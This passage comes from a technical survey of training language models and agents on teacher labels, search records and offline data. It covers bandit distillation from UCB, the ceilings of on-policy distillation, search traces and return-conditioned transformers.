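The researchers compared four kinds of training. SFT trained the model on about 32,000 of the teacher's decisions, with the calculation written out. The other three used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a high score, and differed only in the score. One used the bandit's reward. Another rated each choice by its arm's true mean reward, on a scale from the worst arm to the best, which removes the noise but requires knowing the true means. The last gave 1 point when the model chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise, so it also trained the model to imitate UCB, but the model had to learn its own way of reaching UCB's choice.

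Training episodes lasted 50 rounds and test episodes 300. These are the results for the larger model:

| Policy | Average reward | Share of rounds on the best arm | Episodes that never return to the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% |
| UCB (the teacher) | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
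| SFT on UCB's decisions | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, bandit reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, true means | 1.01 | 81.1% | 6.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |

The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best arm more often than UCB did, but it also abandoned the best arm for good in twice as many episodes. Its written reasoning suggests why. In 98% of cases it mentioned a slightly different formula:

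$$\bar\mu_t(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_t(a)+1)}{n_t(a)}}$$

In the teacher's formula, the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing, because $t$ grows while $n_t(a)$ stays the same. In the altered formula, the bonus depends only on how many times the model has tried the arm, so it stays fixed until the model tries the arm again.

Suppose one of two arms averages 0.75 and the other has averaged 0 over two tries. Under the teacher's formula, the second arm's bonus reaches 0.70 by round 50 and 0.83 by round 240, when UCB tries it again. Under the altered formula with the same constant, the bonus remains at 0.37, so the model never tries that arm again as long as the first arm's average stays high. This usually avoids a wasted try. But an arm with a true mean of 1 will average 0 or less over its first two tries about 8% of the time, in which case the model abandons the better arm.

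The score did not reward the model for beating UCB, and Chen and colleagues attribute its greedier strategy to two other causes. First, UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average as an episode goes on, so the model can collect most of the points by doing the same. Second, the model did use the correct formula early in training, but it often miscalculated the logarithms and square roots and so failed to earn the point. Training then seems to have discouraged the formula, even though the errors were in the arithmetic. The greedier strategy happened to suit these bandits, but it did badly on others where the noise was large compared with the differences between arms.

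The lead over the teacher is also small and uncertain. The test had 64 episodes, so 4.7% and 9.4% are three episodes and six. Within an episode, the trained models tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, so a five-point gap in the third column also amounts to about three episodes. The average rewards differ by 0.01. The researchers kept the saved version of each model with the lowest regret, which favours the trained models if the selection and test episodes overlap. With the smaller model, the same method chose the best arm in only 71.2% of rounds, well below UCB.

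This teacher does not use the distribution of the arms' means or the length of the episode, so a policy designed for exactly these bandits could beat it. Even if the model clearly outperformed the teacher, that would not mean it had exceeded an upper limit on performance.

The study gives clearer evidence on how a teacher's signals compare with the task's own reward. The smaller model chose the best arm in 80.8% of rounds after SFT, but in only 49.1% after reinforcement learning on the bandit reward and 56.9% with the score based on true means. A teacher's label provides immediate feedback on each decision, whereas the benefit of an exploratory choice may appear in the bandit's reward only many rounds later, so training has to determine which choice produced it. However, SFT models trained on rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic errors when tested with negative rewards. In one such test, the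 larger model's choice contradicted its own calculation 78% of the time.

### Two ceilings in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's usual score for a token $u_i$ that the student has written is

$$\log\pi_T(u_i\mid u_{<i})-\log\pi_S(u_i\mid u_{<i})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. A token becomes more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The loss reaches its minimum when the two models' probabilities match, whether or not the answers are right.

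*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports two ceilings for this method. The study used Qwen3-8B to teach mathematics to student models with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Some students answered directly and others reasoned at length first. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three benchmarks. "Many attempts" counts a problem as solved if any of 32 or 48 attempts succeeded.

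| Student | Before: one attempt | Before: many attempts | After: one attempt | Teacher: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| 1.7B, direct | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.6B, direct | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| 4B, reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

The first limit is how many problems the student could already solve given many attempts. In all 27 combinations of student, training route and benchmark, the student solved fewer problems in one attempt after distillation than it had in many attempts before. This limit is loose, because a student that solves every problem 5% of the time would solve 91% of them at least once in 48 attempts. The source of the gains is more informative. Problems the student had never solved before distillation made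 up between 23% and 60% of the total but contributed at most an eighth of the improvement.

The second ceiling is the teacher's accuracy, and the smaller students stayed further below it. With lengthy reasoning, they fell short partly because they did not always finish. The share of attempts in which the 0.6B student marked no answer rose from 33% to 58%. The teacher gave a high score to ending the reasoning where a student had already stopped, but in a typical response that ran on, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. A student that kept going therefore got almost no signal to stop.

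Other experiments suggest that the first ceiling depends on the task. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured success over as many as 1,024 attempts for eight pairs of student and teacher. Distillation raised this success rate by 7 to 18 points in the four pairs trained on code or factual questions, but lowered it by 2.5 to 7.9 points in three of the four trained on mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy rose in all eight. Distillation can therefore increase what a student is able to solve over many attempts, though in these averages a single attempt after distillation still solved less than many attempts had before.

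A synthetic experiment in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) probably broke the first ceiling. Accuracy on a new skill rose from near zero to above 95% in all four models. When the answers depended on facts that the student lacked, accuracy never passed about 30%. These figures come from the training prompts, so they measure what the students could learn from the scores, not how well they generalised.

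A teacher's accuracy may also be a poor guide to how much a student can learn from its scores. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that distillation from a teacher with additional training worked even on problems the teacher had got wrong, while distillation from a teacher with the same training recipe as the student was ineffective even on problems the teacher had got right.

### Passing the teacher and falling back

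Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Teacher* that agents can temporarily exceed the second ceiling. They trained two small models, each with a much larger teacher from the same model family, on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments. The last column shows SPOD, their modified method.

| Student and task | Teacher | Student before | Peak | End of training | SPOD |
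|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 80.0% | 11.6% | 86.1% | 80.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 34.1% | 7.9% | 44.0% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 42.4% | 6.1% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 55.9% |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 68.9% | 16.5% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemma, WebShop | 38.0% | 27.3% | 44.3% | 40.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 61.1% | 22.6% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 61.7% |

In five of the six cases, the student passed its teacher and then lost some or all of its lead. The researchers picked the peaks using the test results, which exaggerates them a little. That could account for the two-point lead on ScienceWorld, but hardly for the 14-point lead on ALFWorld.

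Zhong and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two effects that run at different speeds. Distillation repairs the student's bad decisions, and it erodes good decisions to which the teacher gives a low probability. Their simplest model is a task that requires two correct decisions. Let $p_i$ be the student's probability of getting decision $i$ right and $q_i$ the teacher's. Training changes the student at the rate

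$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\lambda_i\,p_i(1-p_i)(q_i-p_i)$$

so each $p_i$ moves towards $q_i$, whether that means up or down. Suppose the teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time and so succeeds in 68.9% of episodes. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, for a success rate of 9.9%. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one decays, there is a time when the student is near 99% on one and 83% on the other, and success peaks at 82%. Then the strong decision slowly falls to 83% as well, and the student ends up level with its teacher. The distillation loss falls the whole time, so it gives no warning of the decline. A student that starts no better than its teacher at either decision never overtakes it in this model.

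The training records show both effects. In one ALFWorld task, heating an apple, the student's probability of going to the microwave rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87 in 15 updates. The probability of the next good action, heating the apple, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it only 0.076, but the student now completed the task. Later in training, the losses outweighed the gains. The researchers examined 25 tasks that the Qwen student could do at its peak but not at the end. In each earlier success, they found the action whose probability had fallen most. In 92% of cases, the teacher gave that action a lower probability than the student did. This method was bound to find large falls, but they were typically 41-fold in these tasks and only sevenfold in tasks that the student could still do.

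The simple model fits the fall better than the rise, because it assumes that the student is better than the teacher at something from the start. The researchers traced successful Gemma actions that the teacher disfavoured and found that their median probability before training was only 0.002. The student had acquired most of these strengths during training, presumably because updates aimed at other decisions also changed its behaviour on these ones.

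Another experiment shows more directly that a teacher's action can harm a student. In *Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took states in which the teacher and student differed most, replaced the student's action with the teacher's, and let the student continue. This turned failure into success in 8.8% of cases and success into failure in 10.8%. Harm was more common on WebShop, and rescue was more common on ScienceWorld. In about a fifth of cases, the teacher could usually finish the task after its own action, but the student rarely could.

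Stopping training at the peak only partly helps, because different tasks peak at different times. For Gemma on ALFWorld, success at examining objects under a lamp peaked at 15 updates and later fell from 74% to 28%, while success at heating and cooling peaked at 30 updates and held. Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD) instead adjusts the training signal action by action. If an episode succeeded and the teacher gave an action a lower probability than the student did, SPOD removes the teacher's score for that action. It also adds a penalty whenever the action's probability is below 0.5.

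Adding the penalty and removing the teacher's score work better together than either does alone. Suppose the teacher gives a successful action a probability of 0.16. The penalty can raise the action's probability to 0.5 if the score is removed, but only to 0.4 if the score stays, because the two balance there. On ALFWorld, the Qwen student ended at 84.5% with the penalty alone, 87.8% with the scores removed alone, and 91.0% with both changes.

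In all six cases, SPOD's final models beat the best performance that ordinary distillation reached during training, but the method is not pure imitation, because it requires labels showing which episodes succeeded. Like cost-to-go labels, these give information about results that the teacher's action probabilities don't contain. They are also crude, because a successful episode may include useless actions, and SPOD protects those too.

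### Whether the two findings conflict

The agent experiments don't test the first ceiling, because Zhong and colleagues measured success per attempt and not how many tasks the students could do in many attempts before training. An agent that succeeds 11.6% of the time might already have been able to do most of the tasks occasionally.

The findings on the second ceiling differ but are compatible. The mathematics students never passed their teacher, and their scores, checked every 20 training steps, never peaked and then declined. A likely reason is that these students had few strengths that their teacher lacked. The agents' teachers had major weaknesses. The Gemma teacher completed every ALFWorld task that required just picking up an object and putting it somewhere, but only 36% of those that also required cleaning it, so its student had a lot to gain. Gemma on ScienceWorld was the only agent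 that never passed its teacher in ordinary distillation, and the teacher's success rate there was its second highest relative to the other tasks in its family. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it by varying the teacher's weaknesses.

The second ceiling isn't fixed for mathematics either. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the gaps between teacher and student were 3.5 times as large on style tokens as on mathematical ones, so much of ordinary distillation consists of copying the teacher's writing style. Their method sets the size of each update by how far the student has already moved from its own pretrained version, and uses the teacher only to decide whether to continue in that direction. In all five pairings of student and teacher, it beat ordinary distillation by 8 to 10 points on average over six benchmarks.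 An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way scored higher than its 30-billion-parameter teacher, which averaged 73.8%.

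## What exploratory data teaches that optimal actions do not

A teacher's labels show a student which action to take, but contain much less information about which other actions are possible, where they lead, and how to recover from the bad ones. For the battery with *p* = 0.8 and two periods left, an optimal record never shows what happens when the device works at level 1. Exploratory data includes such actions, but many of them serve no purpose. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) compares the two kinds of data directly.

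### Knowing the rules and reaching the goal

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on plans for the blocks world with three to five blocks and for a simplified delivery task with aeroplanes and packages. Each training text gave a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions. The plans came from three generators:

- A planner solved randomly generated problems. Emami and colleagues call these plans optimal, but the planner searches with heuristics, so some plans may not be the shortest.
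- A random walk picked uniformly among the valid actions for a few steps. The state where it stopped became the plan's goal, and the next walk started from there.
- A cycle-free random walk did the same but could not return to a state it had already visited.

Suppose three blocks stand on the table and the arm picks one up. It can then put the block back or stack it on either of the others. An ordinary random walk therefore undoes its first move a third of the time, which a cycle-free walk never does.

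Each generator supplied the same number of plans, about 22,000 for the blocks world and 16,000 for deliveries. Nobody chose a random walk's actions in order to reach its goal, yet every walk is a correct plan for reaching the state where it ended. Write $A(s)$ for the valid actions in state $s$ and $P(g\mid s,a)$ for the chance that a walk that takes action $a$ there will end at $g$. Among walks that pass through $s$ and end at $g$, Bayes' rule gives the share that take $a$:

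$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'\in A(s)}P(g\mid s,a')}$$

An imitator therefore learns to prefer actions that often lead to the goal, although no label marks any action as good.

On new problems of a familiar size, models from all three generators reached the goal in 97% to 100% of cases. (Some variants that also wrote out every intermediate state did far worse until they had more training plans.)

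To test whether the models knew the rules, the researchers stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, valid or not, and ranked the actions by the probability the model gave to their tokens. A model passed only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one. Averaged over both domains, with and without written states, the pass rate was 81% for random walks, 29% for cycle-free walks and 9% for the planner's plans. The table shows results for the blocks-world models that wrote only actions.

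| Training plans | Ranking test passed, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | All actions valid, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 97% | 0% | 72% |
| Cycle-free random walks | 36% | 99% | 53% | 53% |
| Planner's plans | 9% | 100% | 59% | 64% |

The 9% score is roughly what the loss function should produce. A model that copies a planner gives nearly all the probability to the planner's action, so tiny differences decide how the other actions rank. A random walk takes many different valid actions, so a model that imitates it gives all of them some probability. Cycle-free walks leave out valid actions such as putting a block straight back, which probably explains their lower score. The test is also strict, since a random ranking would pass only about once in 4,000 attempts if three out of thirty actions were valid. Even 9% therefore suggests that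 the model has learned something about the rules.

The models' internal activations support this. Linear probes could separate valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in the middle layers of every model, including those trained on the planner's plans. These models therefore contain information about which actions are valid that their output probabilities don't show. It is unknown whether they use this information when planning.

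With six blocks, the model trained on random walks wrote more valid plans than the others but never reached the goal. A model can therefore learn the rules without learning to reach goals. It probably failed because walks that double back end near where they started, so the training plans include few distant goals.

According to the paper's introduction, data with good coverage also generally improves a model's recovery of the rules on unfamiliar problems. In a table caption, the models trained on cycle-free walks are described as more robust to such problems, but for reaching goals they are more robust only than the models trained on ordinary random walks. The models trained on the planner's plans had a higher average than the cycle-free models at every size from six to ten blocks. However, their results varied much more across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points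 at six blocks against 5 for cycle-free walks, so neither kind of data is clearly better.

A natural response is to teach the rules before the goals. *ChainSearch* (2026) does this for an arithmetic search task, because an earlier model had written incorrect sums and states that contradicted each other. The model trains first on random traces that only have to follow the rules, then on solution traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The resulting model answered 71% of problems correctly, though this figure alone doesn't show how much the random stage helped.

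### Search with the mistakes left in

A search program's record can teach both rules and goals, because the program tries actions, abandons those that fail and often ends with a solution. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested such records on Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by computing 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

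The researchers trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 problems. One learned only from solutions, like the three sums above, and the other from complete records of twelve simple search strategies, including dead ends. In one record for the same four numbers, the search goes through 30 intermediate states before reaching a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

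On new problems, the model trained on solutions succeeded 25.7% of the time and the model trained on searches 51.3%, even though 43% of those searches never reached the target. A model trained only on solutions must produce the right first sum immediately, and its training data has no examples of what to do after a wrong one. Training on searches replaces this hard prediction with many easier steps, such as computing a sum, comparing it with the target and going back.

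The search programs limited the model's accuracy here. They solved about 57% of the training problems, and the model finished slightly below their average, though its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the states itself. Further training that favoured correct answers raised accuracy by 5 or 6 points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the twelve strategies had solved.

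The comparison favours the search model in one respect, because it can try many possibilities in a single long answer while the other model gets one attempt. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The solutions-only model used its share to write several independent answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. On Countdown it now beat the search model at every budget. On hard Sudoku puzzles the search model won. (This way of scoring suits games like these, where checking an answer is easy.)

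Qin and colleagues found that the Countdown search model had learned the flaws in its program's search. It made many mistakes on the problems where the program had made many, while the solutions-only model usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the problems it solved. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but the model then approached the success rate of that mixture and still struggled to beat the solutions-only model. Omitting one step from each record, so that the model had to compute it internally, made the two models perform roughly equally.

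The result on Sudoku may differ partly because the program that wrote the records was better, solving 98% of the puzzles.

Leaving mistakes out of the training data can do far more harm when a wrong turn is hard to undo. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this for a maze in which a fork leads to $W$ corridors, one of which ends at the target. The model can't tell which corridor is right. Each corridor has $K$ sections, and $L$ parallel passages cross each section. Pretraining has taught the model all the legal steps, which it takes with equal probability.

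Fine-tuning on shortest paths teaches the model to walk forward. Those paths contain no backward steps, so after a dead end its behaviour remains random. Each time it gets back across a section, one exit leads on towards the fork and $L$ passages lead back to the dead end. The expected time to reach the target is therefore of order

$$W L^K\quad\text{instead of}\quad WK$$

for a model that has learned to back out. With five passages and ten sections, $L^K$ is about ten million, while $K$ is ten.

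Wei and Kim show that reinforcement learning teaches the model to back out. Supervised training on that model's records then teaches a fresh model the same skill, so the supervised method failed earlier because its data lacked backward steps. The size of the gap depends on using a very simple model that learns each transition separately. A transformer might apply some of what it learns about walking forward to walking back.

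Search records can also help a model solve problems larger than those in its training data. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models to find the only route through grids of up to 10 × 10 cells and tested them on grids of up to 20 × 20. The table shows how often a model wrote the optimal route when it had to give the whole route at once. "Search tree" means the model first listed the moves it could make from each cell it considered, then traced the route through them.

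| Text before the route | Worked from the start | Worked back from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Correct path only | 25.2% | 26.5% |
| Search tree | 61.8% | 76.5% |

The final routes in the training data were the same in every row, so the improvement came from the text before the routes. Writing out the correct path helped only a little, which suggests that the dead-end branches were important.

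Kim and colleagues also let models move through the grid and see the result of each step. A model trained to carry out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, reached the goal 94.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the best model that wrote a search tree. But the number of steps in the depth-first search grew with the square of the route's length, while the tree-writing model's paths stayed close to the shortest. When each step costs money or can't be undone, the tree-writing model could still be the better choice.

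Optimal actions can still show a searcher where it should have gone, as *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) found on Countdown. The researchers started with a known solution to each problem and a model trained on search records. When they gave the model the first correct step, its search succeeded 73% of the time, and two steps raised this to 92%. However, the resulting texts were unlike the model's own searches, and the researchers worried that training on them would damage its ability to search.

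They therefore put the correct steps inside failed searches:

1. The model searches for a solution and fails.
2. A program picks one of the wrong steps it tried and replaces it with the correct one. The earlier wrong attempts stay in the text, and everything after the replacement is deleted.
3. The model continues its search from there. If it fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way.
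4. The model trains on the searches that end in success.

This gave 7 points higher accuracy than training on the model's own unaided successes. After reinforcement learning was added, accuracy reached 75% on targets seen in training and 73% on new ones, compared with 65% and 66% for reinforcement learning without the inserted steps. A bonus reward for finding the correct steps raised the 65% and 66% by less than a point. The optimal steps therefore helped much more as examples of how to rescue a failing search than as the basis for an extra reward.

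### Records of an agent that is learning

The search programs in these experiments were given the rules and the target. An agent in a new bandit or a dark room has to discover what brings reward, and its early attempts look very different from its later ones. Algorithm Distillation, in which a transformer learns to copy an algorithm's whole learning history, depends on that difference.

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *EVOLVE* that the history of a learning agent differs from the records of a fixed policy because the agent's action in the same state changes as it improves. A model can predict these changes only if it reads the earlier episodes and learns how experience alters the agent's behaviour.

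Laskin and colleagues tested whether the poor early episodes mattered by training the same kind of transformer on expert episodes alone. In most of their test environments, this model failed to explore and improve on new tasks, while the model trained on learning histories improved in all of them. As in the two-door game, the likely reason is that an expert that knows the goal never has to look for it.

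A model trained by this kind of imitation cannot be expected to do better than the source algorithm does by the end of its history, but it can reach that level sooner. If the training text keeps only every tenth episode, an improvement that took 1,000 episodes appears to take 100. Laskin and colleagues found that their model could learn from less experience than the algorithm that produced its data. Skipping episodes must have a limit, because a history with too many gaps no longer contains the evidence that justified each improvement.

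Nie and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose language models, using UCB as a near-optimal oracle. They tested the models on 16 bandit configurations, with 5 or 20 arms described as videos or items of clothing, and on two film-recommendation tasks in which the best choice depends on the user.

The models needed the help. In one group of bandits, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a summary of its results so far before each choice. It still hardly learned anything, choosing the best arm 9% of the time over the first 100 rounds and 11% across 1,000 rounds. UCB's share rose from 33% to 65% over the same periods.

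The researchers fine-tuned Flash to predict UCB's choices from earlier choices and rewards. They measured performance by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which a model earned significantly more reward over 30 runs.

| | Bandits | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Flash before training | 27.7% | 0% |
| Flash trained on UCB's choices | 65.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45.5% | 7.1% |
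| UCB | 90.6% | 96.4% |

The fine-tuned model overtook a larger one but remained well behind UCB. Win rates measure how often a model earns more reward, but not how much more. For films, Flash's win rate rose sharply, to 89.3%, when a program also calculated UCB's estimate and exploration bonus for each option and put them in both the training text and the prompt. But the model then only had to add two numbers for each film and choose the largest total, so much of this success is due to the program.

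For bandits, replacing the full record with a condensed one had the opposite effect, reducing the fine-tuned model's win rate to 28.3%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the full sequence of choices and rewards helps a model learn finer details of UCB's strategy.

What the model learned also depended on the bandits in its training data. Its win rate was 65.6% after training on records from a hard bandit, with 20 arms and small differences between them, but 54.5% after training on an easy one, with five arms and large differences. The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting. Their description suggests that the two sets of records also presented the history differently, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

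These records can teach a method of exploring that also works, though less well, on bandits other than those that produced them. A model trained on easy bandits with five arms had a win rate of 48.4% on hard bandits with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model.

UCB sets the ceiling here, since even a perfect copy would repeat any trials that a better algorithm would skip.

### Learning from consequences without a reward

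Search programs and bandit algorithms take little compute to run, but nobody has an equivalent for most websites or software tools. An agent can usually try an action there and see what happens. *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, a 2025 paper, turns these trials into training data without any reward signal.

At the states in expert demonstrations, the agent proposes actions other than the expert's, carries them out and records what follows, such as an error message, an empty search page or an unexpected change to a form. The paper uses these records in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the model first learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, then trains on the expert's actions. In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own alternatives and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better.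 It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

In tests across eight environments, from household text games to web navigation, both methods generally outperformed imitation alone, including on unfamiliar tasks. Models trained this way were also a better starting point for later reinforcement learning in environments that provided a reward.

World modelling resembles teaching rules first and goals second, but it uses the agent's own attempts instead of random walks. These attempts are probably more relevant than random ones because they include the mistakes the agent tends to make. Relying on the agent's tendencies also limits coverage, since the data leaves out any action the agent never tries, however useful it would be.

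The model still learns to take the expert's action. If one of the agent's alternatives was better, the method has no reward to show this, and self-reflection would train the model to justify the worse choice. An agent can learn what an action does by observing its consequences, but to choose a better action than the expert's, it also needs some measure of which consequences are good.

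## Learning a better policy from imperfect records

Rewards can supply that measure. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records, which include rewards. It may still find a better policy than the one that produced the records, because a record of poor play often contains good stretches.

### Joining two poor records

Suppose the battery has an exact gauge and *p* = 1, so charging always adds a level and working always uses one. The device starts at level 1 with four periods to go, and the data consist of two records:

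| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | level 1, charge | level 2, work | level 1, work | level 0, charge | 0.293 |
| Record B | level 1, work | level 0, charge | level 1, charge | level 2, work | 0.293 |

Record A starts well and ends badly, and record B does the reverse. Both are at level 1 halfway through, so the second half of B could follow the first half of A. The joined sequence (charge, work, charge, work) earns 0.404.

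Imitating the records does not produce this better policy. At the start and halfway through, the data contain one "charge" and one "work", so an imitator given only the level and the period picks each with equal probability and earns 0.293 on average. An imitator given the whole history does no better. After it charges and then works, it copies record A's poor ending because only record A begins this way.

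Value learning applies Bellman's equation to the recorded transitions, here taking the maximum over recorded actions only. Halfway through, charging is worth −0.02 + 2/9 = 0.202 and working is worth 1/9 − 0.02 = 0.091. Level 1 is therefore worth 0.202 at that point, whichever record reached it. Applying the equation to the first action gives 0.404 for charging and 0.293 for working. The learned policy therefore charges both times and earns more than either record.

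This policy is still not optimal. Charging twice and then working twice would earn 0.516, but neither record includes charging at level 2, so the data contain no evidence about what happens there. To join the two records, the learner must also recognise that they reach the same state halfway through. A transformer that takes the whole history as input receives a different history from each record at that point, and it has to learn that the difference doesn't matter.

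### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to get good behaviour out of mixed records without learning values. It adds the return-to-go, $\hat R_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}r_{t'}$, to the text before each action and trains the model to maximise

$$\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid \hat R_1,s_1,a_1,\dots,\hat R_t,s_t)$$

This method imitates recorded actions, each labeled with the return that followed. At test time, the user sets a high target return and subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives.

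In the battery example, a target of 0.293 fits both records, so the model picks one at random. If it charges and works, the remaining target is 0.091, which matches the poor ending of record A. A target of 0.404 is no safer, because no record earned that much, so the first action is a guess. If the model happens to charge first, the remaining target halfway is 0.202, which in the data goes with charging. A model that ignored how it had reached level 1 would then complete the join, but its training doesn't ensure this. Lee and colleagues note more generally that there is little reason to expect sensible behavior from the model when the target is higher than any record achieved. Moeini and colleagues cite a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) that, without strong assumptions, such a model can't join poor trajectories into an optimal one when its context holds only a single trajectory.

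Return conditioning also fails to distinguish luck from skill. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Every record with a return of 1 contains the gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and gets 0.1 on average.

A model can sometimes combine parts of several records in its prompt. Lee and colleagues trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) on expert demonstrations of two of the three tasks in a version of Darkroom. They then put demonstrations of the same two tasks in its prompt and asked it to solve the third. It combined pieces of both into an optimal path, though the evidence is an example path, not a success rate.

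### Labels from a trained agent

The simplest way to replace DPT's optimal labels is to train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on each task and copy its choices. Lee and colleagues did this in Darkroom with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, training one agent for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 training goals. They took the action labels from the trained agents and the records from the episodes those agents had produced while learning, and kept the loss the same.

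The resulting model did about as well as DPT with optimal labels. It also did better than Algorithm Distillation, which had the same data but copied the agents' whole learning histories. The model was slightly worse in some settings when records of random play replaced the PPO episodes.

The method doesn't need an exact solver, but it still needs an oracle for each task. That oracle is a separately trained, near-optimal PPO agent, and together the agents took eight million steps in the environment. The method suits tasks where trial and error in a simulator takes little compute. It doesn't help someone who has only old records, and if PPO fails to find a good policy, the labels will be bad too.

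### Giving good actions more weight

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, use the recorded actions themselves as labels but count the better ones more heavily. Write $\pi_b$ for the policy that collected the data and $A^b$ for its advantage function. Their method, the Decision Importance Transformer, minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\mathbb E\Big[\exp\!\big(A^b(s,a)/\eta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,D)\Big]$$

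where $D$ is the record in the prompt. For a known task, the best solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A^b(s,a)/\eta\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how far the new policy moves from the old one. For the coin-tosser in the battery task, charging beats working by 0.047. With $\eta=1$, the new policy charges 51% of the time, barely more than the coin-tosser's 50%. With $\eta=0.01$, it charges 99% of the time. Dong and colleagues used $\eta=1$ throughout, on tasks with larger rewards.

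The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement, and this bound is positive when the advantages are small. With exact advantages and a known task, the new policy earns at least as much as $\pi_b$ because the weights shift probability towards actions with higher advantages, the same reason as with cost-to-go labels. But an action that $\pi_b$ never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

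In practice, the advantages have to be estimated, possibly from only one record per task. Dong and colleagues train two more transformers to do this, one for the Q-function and one for the state's value. Each uses the earlier part of a record to predict the reward still to come in that record. Because both models train on all tasks together, what they learn from one task can fill gaps in another.

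The cleanest test uses 20-armed bandits whose rewards share a hidden structure. Randomly generated policies collected the training data, which had no optimal-action labels. The trained model had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, neither of which used the shared structure, and did only slightly worse than DPT trained with optimal-action labels.

The Darkroom and Miniworld data are less clean. Miniworld is a 3D room with four coloured boxes, one of which is the target. At every step, an optimal policy chose the action with a fixed probability, and a random policy chose it otherwise. The researchers set that probability so that the average record earned less than 30% of an optimal record's reward. The records are poor, but the optimal action is still the most common one in every state. As with the mixed Darkroom data of Zhang and colleagues, an imitator that knew the goal and always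 took its most probable action could play optimally without any weighting. Dong and colleagues sampled actions instead, and the unweighted imitator did badly.

As in the battery demonstrations, the recorded actions are also evidence about the information the optimal policy used, which here is the goal. A model loses that evidence when it has to collect its own record. This may partly explain why DPT started ahead of the weighted model on new Darkroom goals but soon fell behind it.

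For two robot-control tasks, the records came from agents that had trained on each task until they stopped improving. The records contain no separate labels for optimal actions, but they include late episodes, when the agents had become competent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs data from policies that earn reasonable rewards, and that it is very unlikely to find near-optimal actions from random play alone.

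### The best first move before random play

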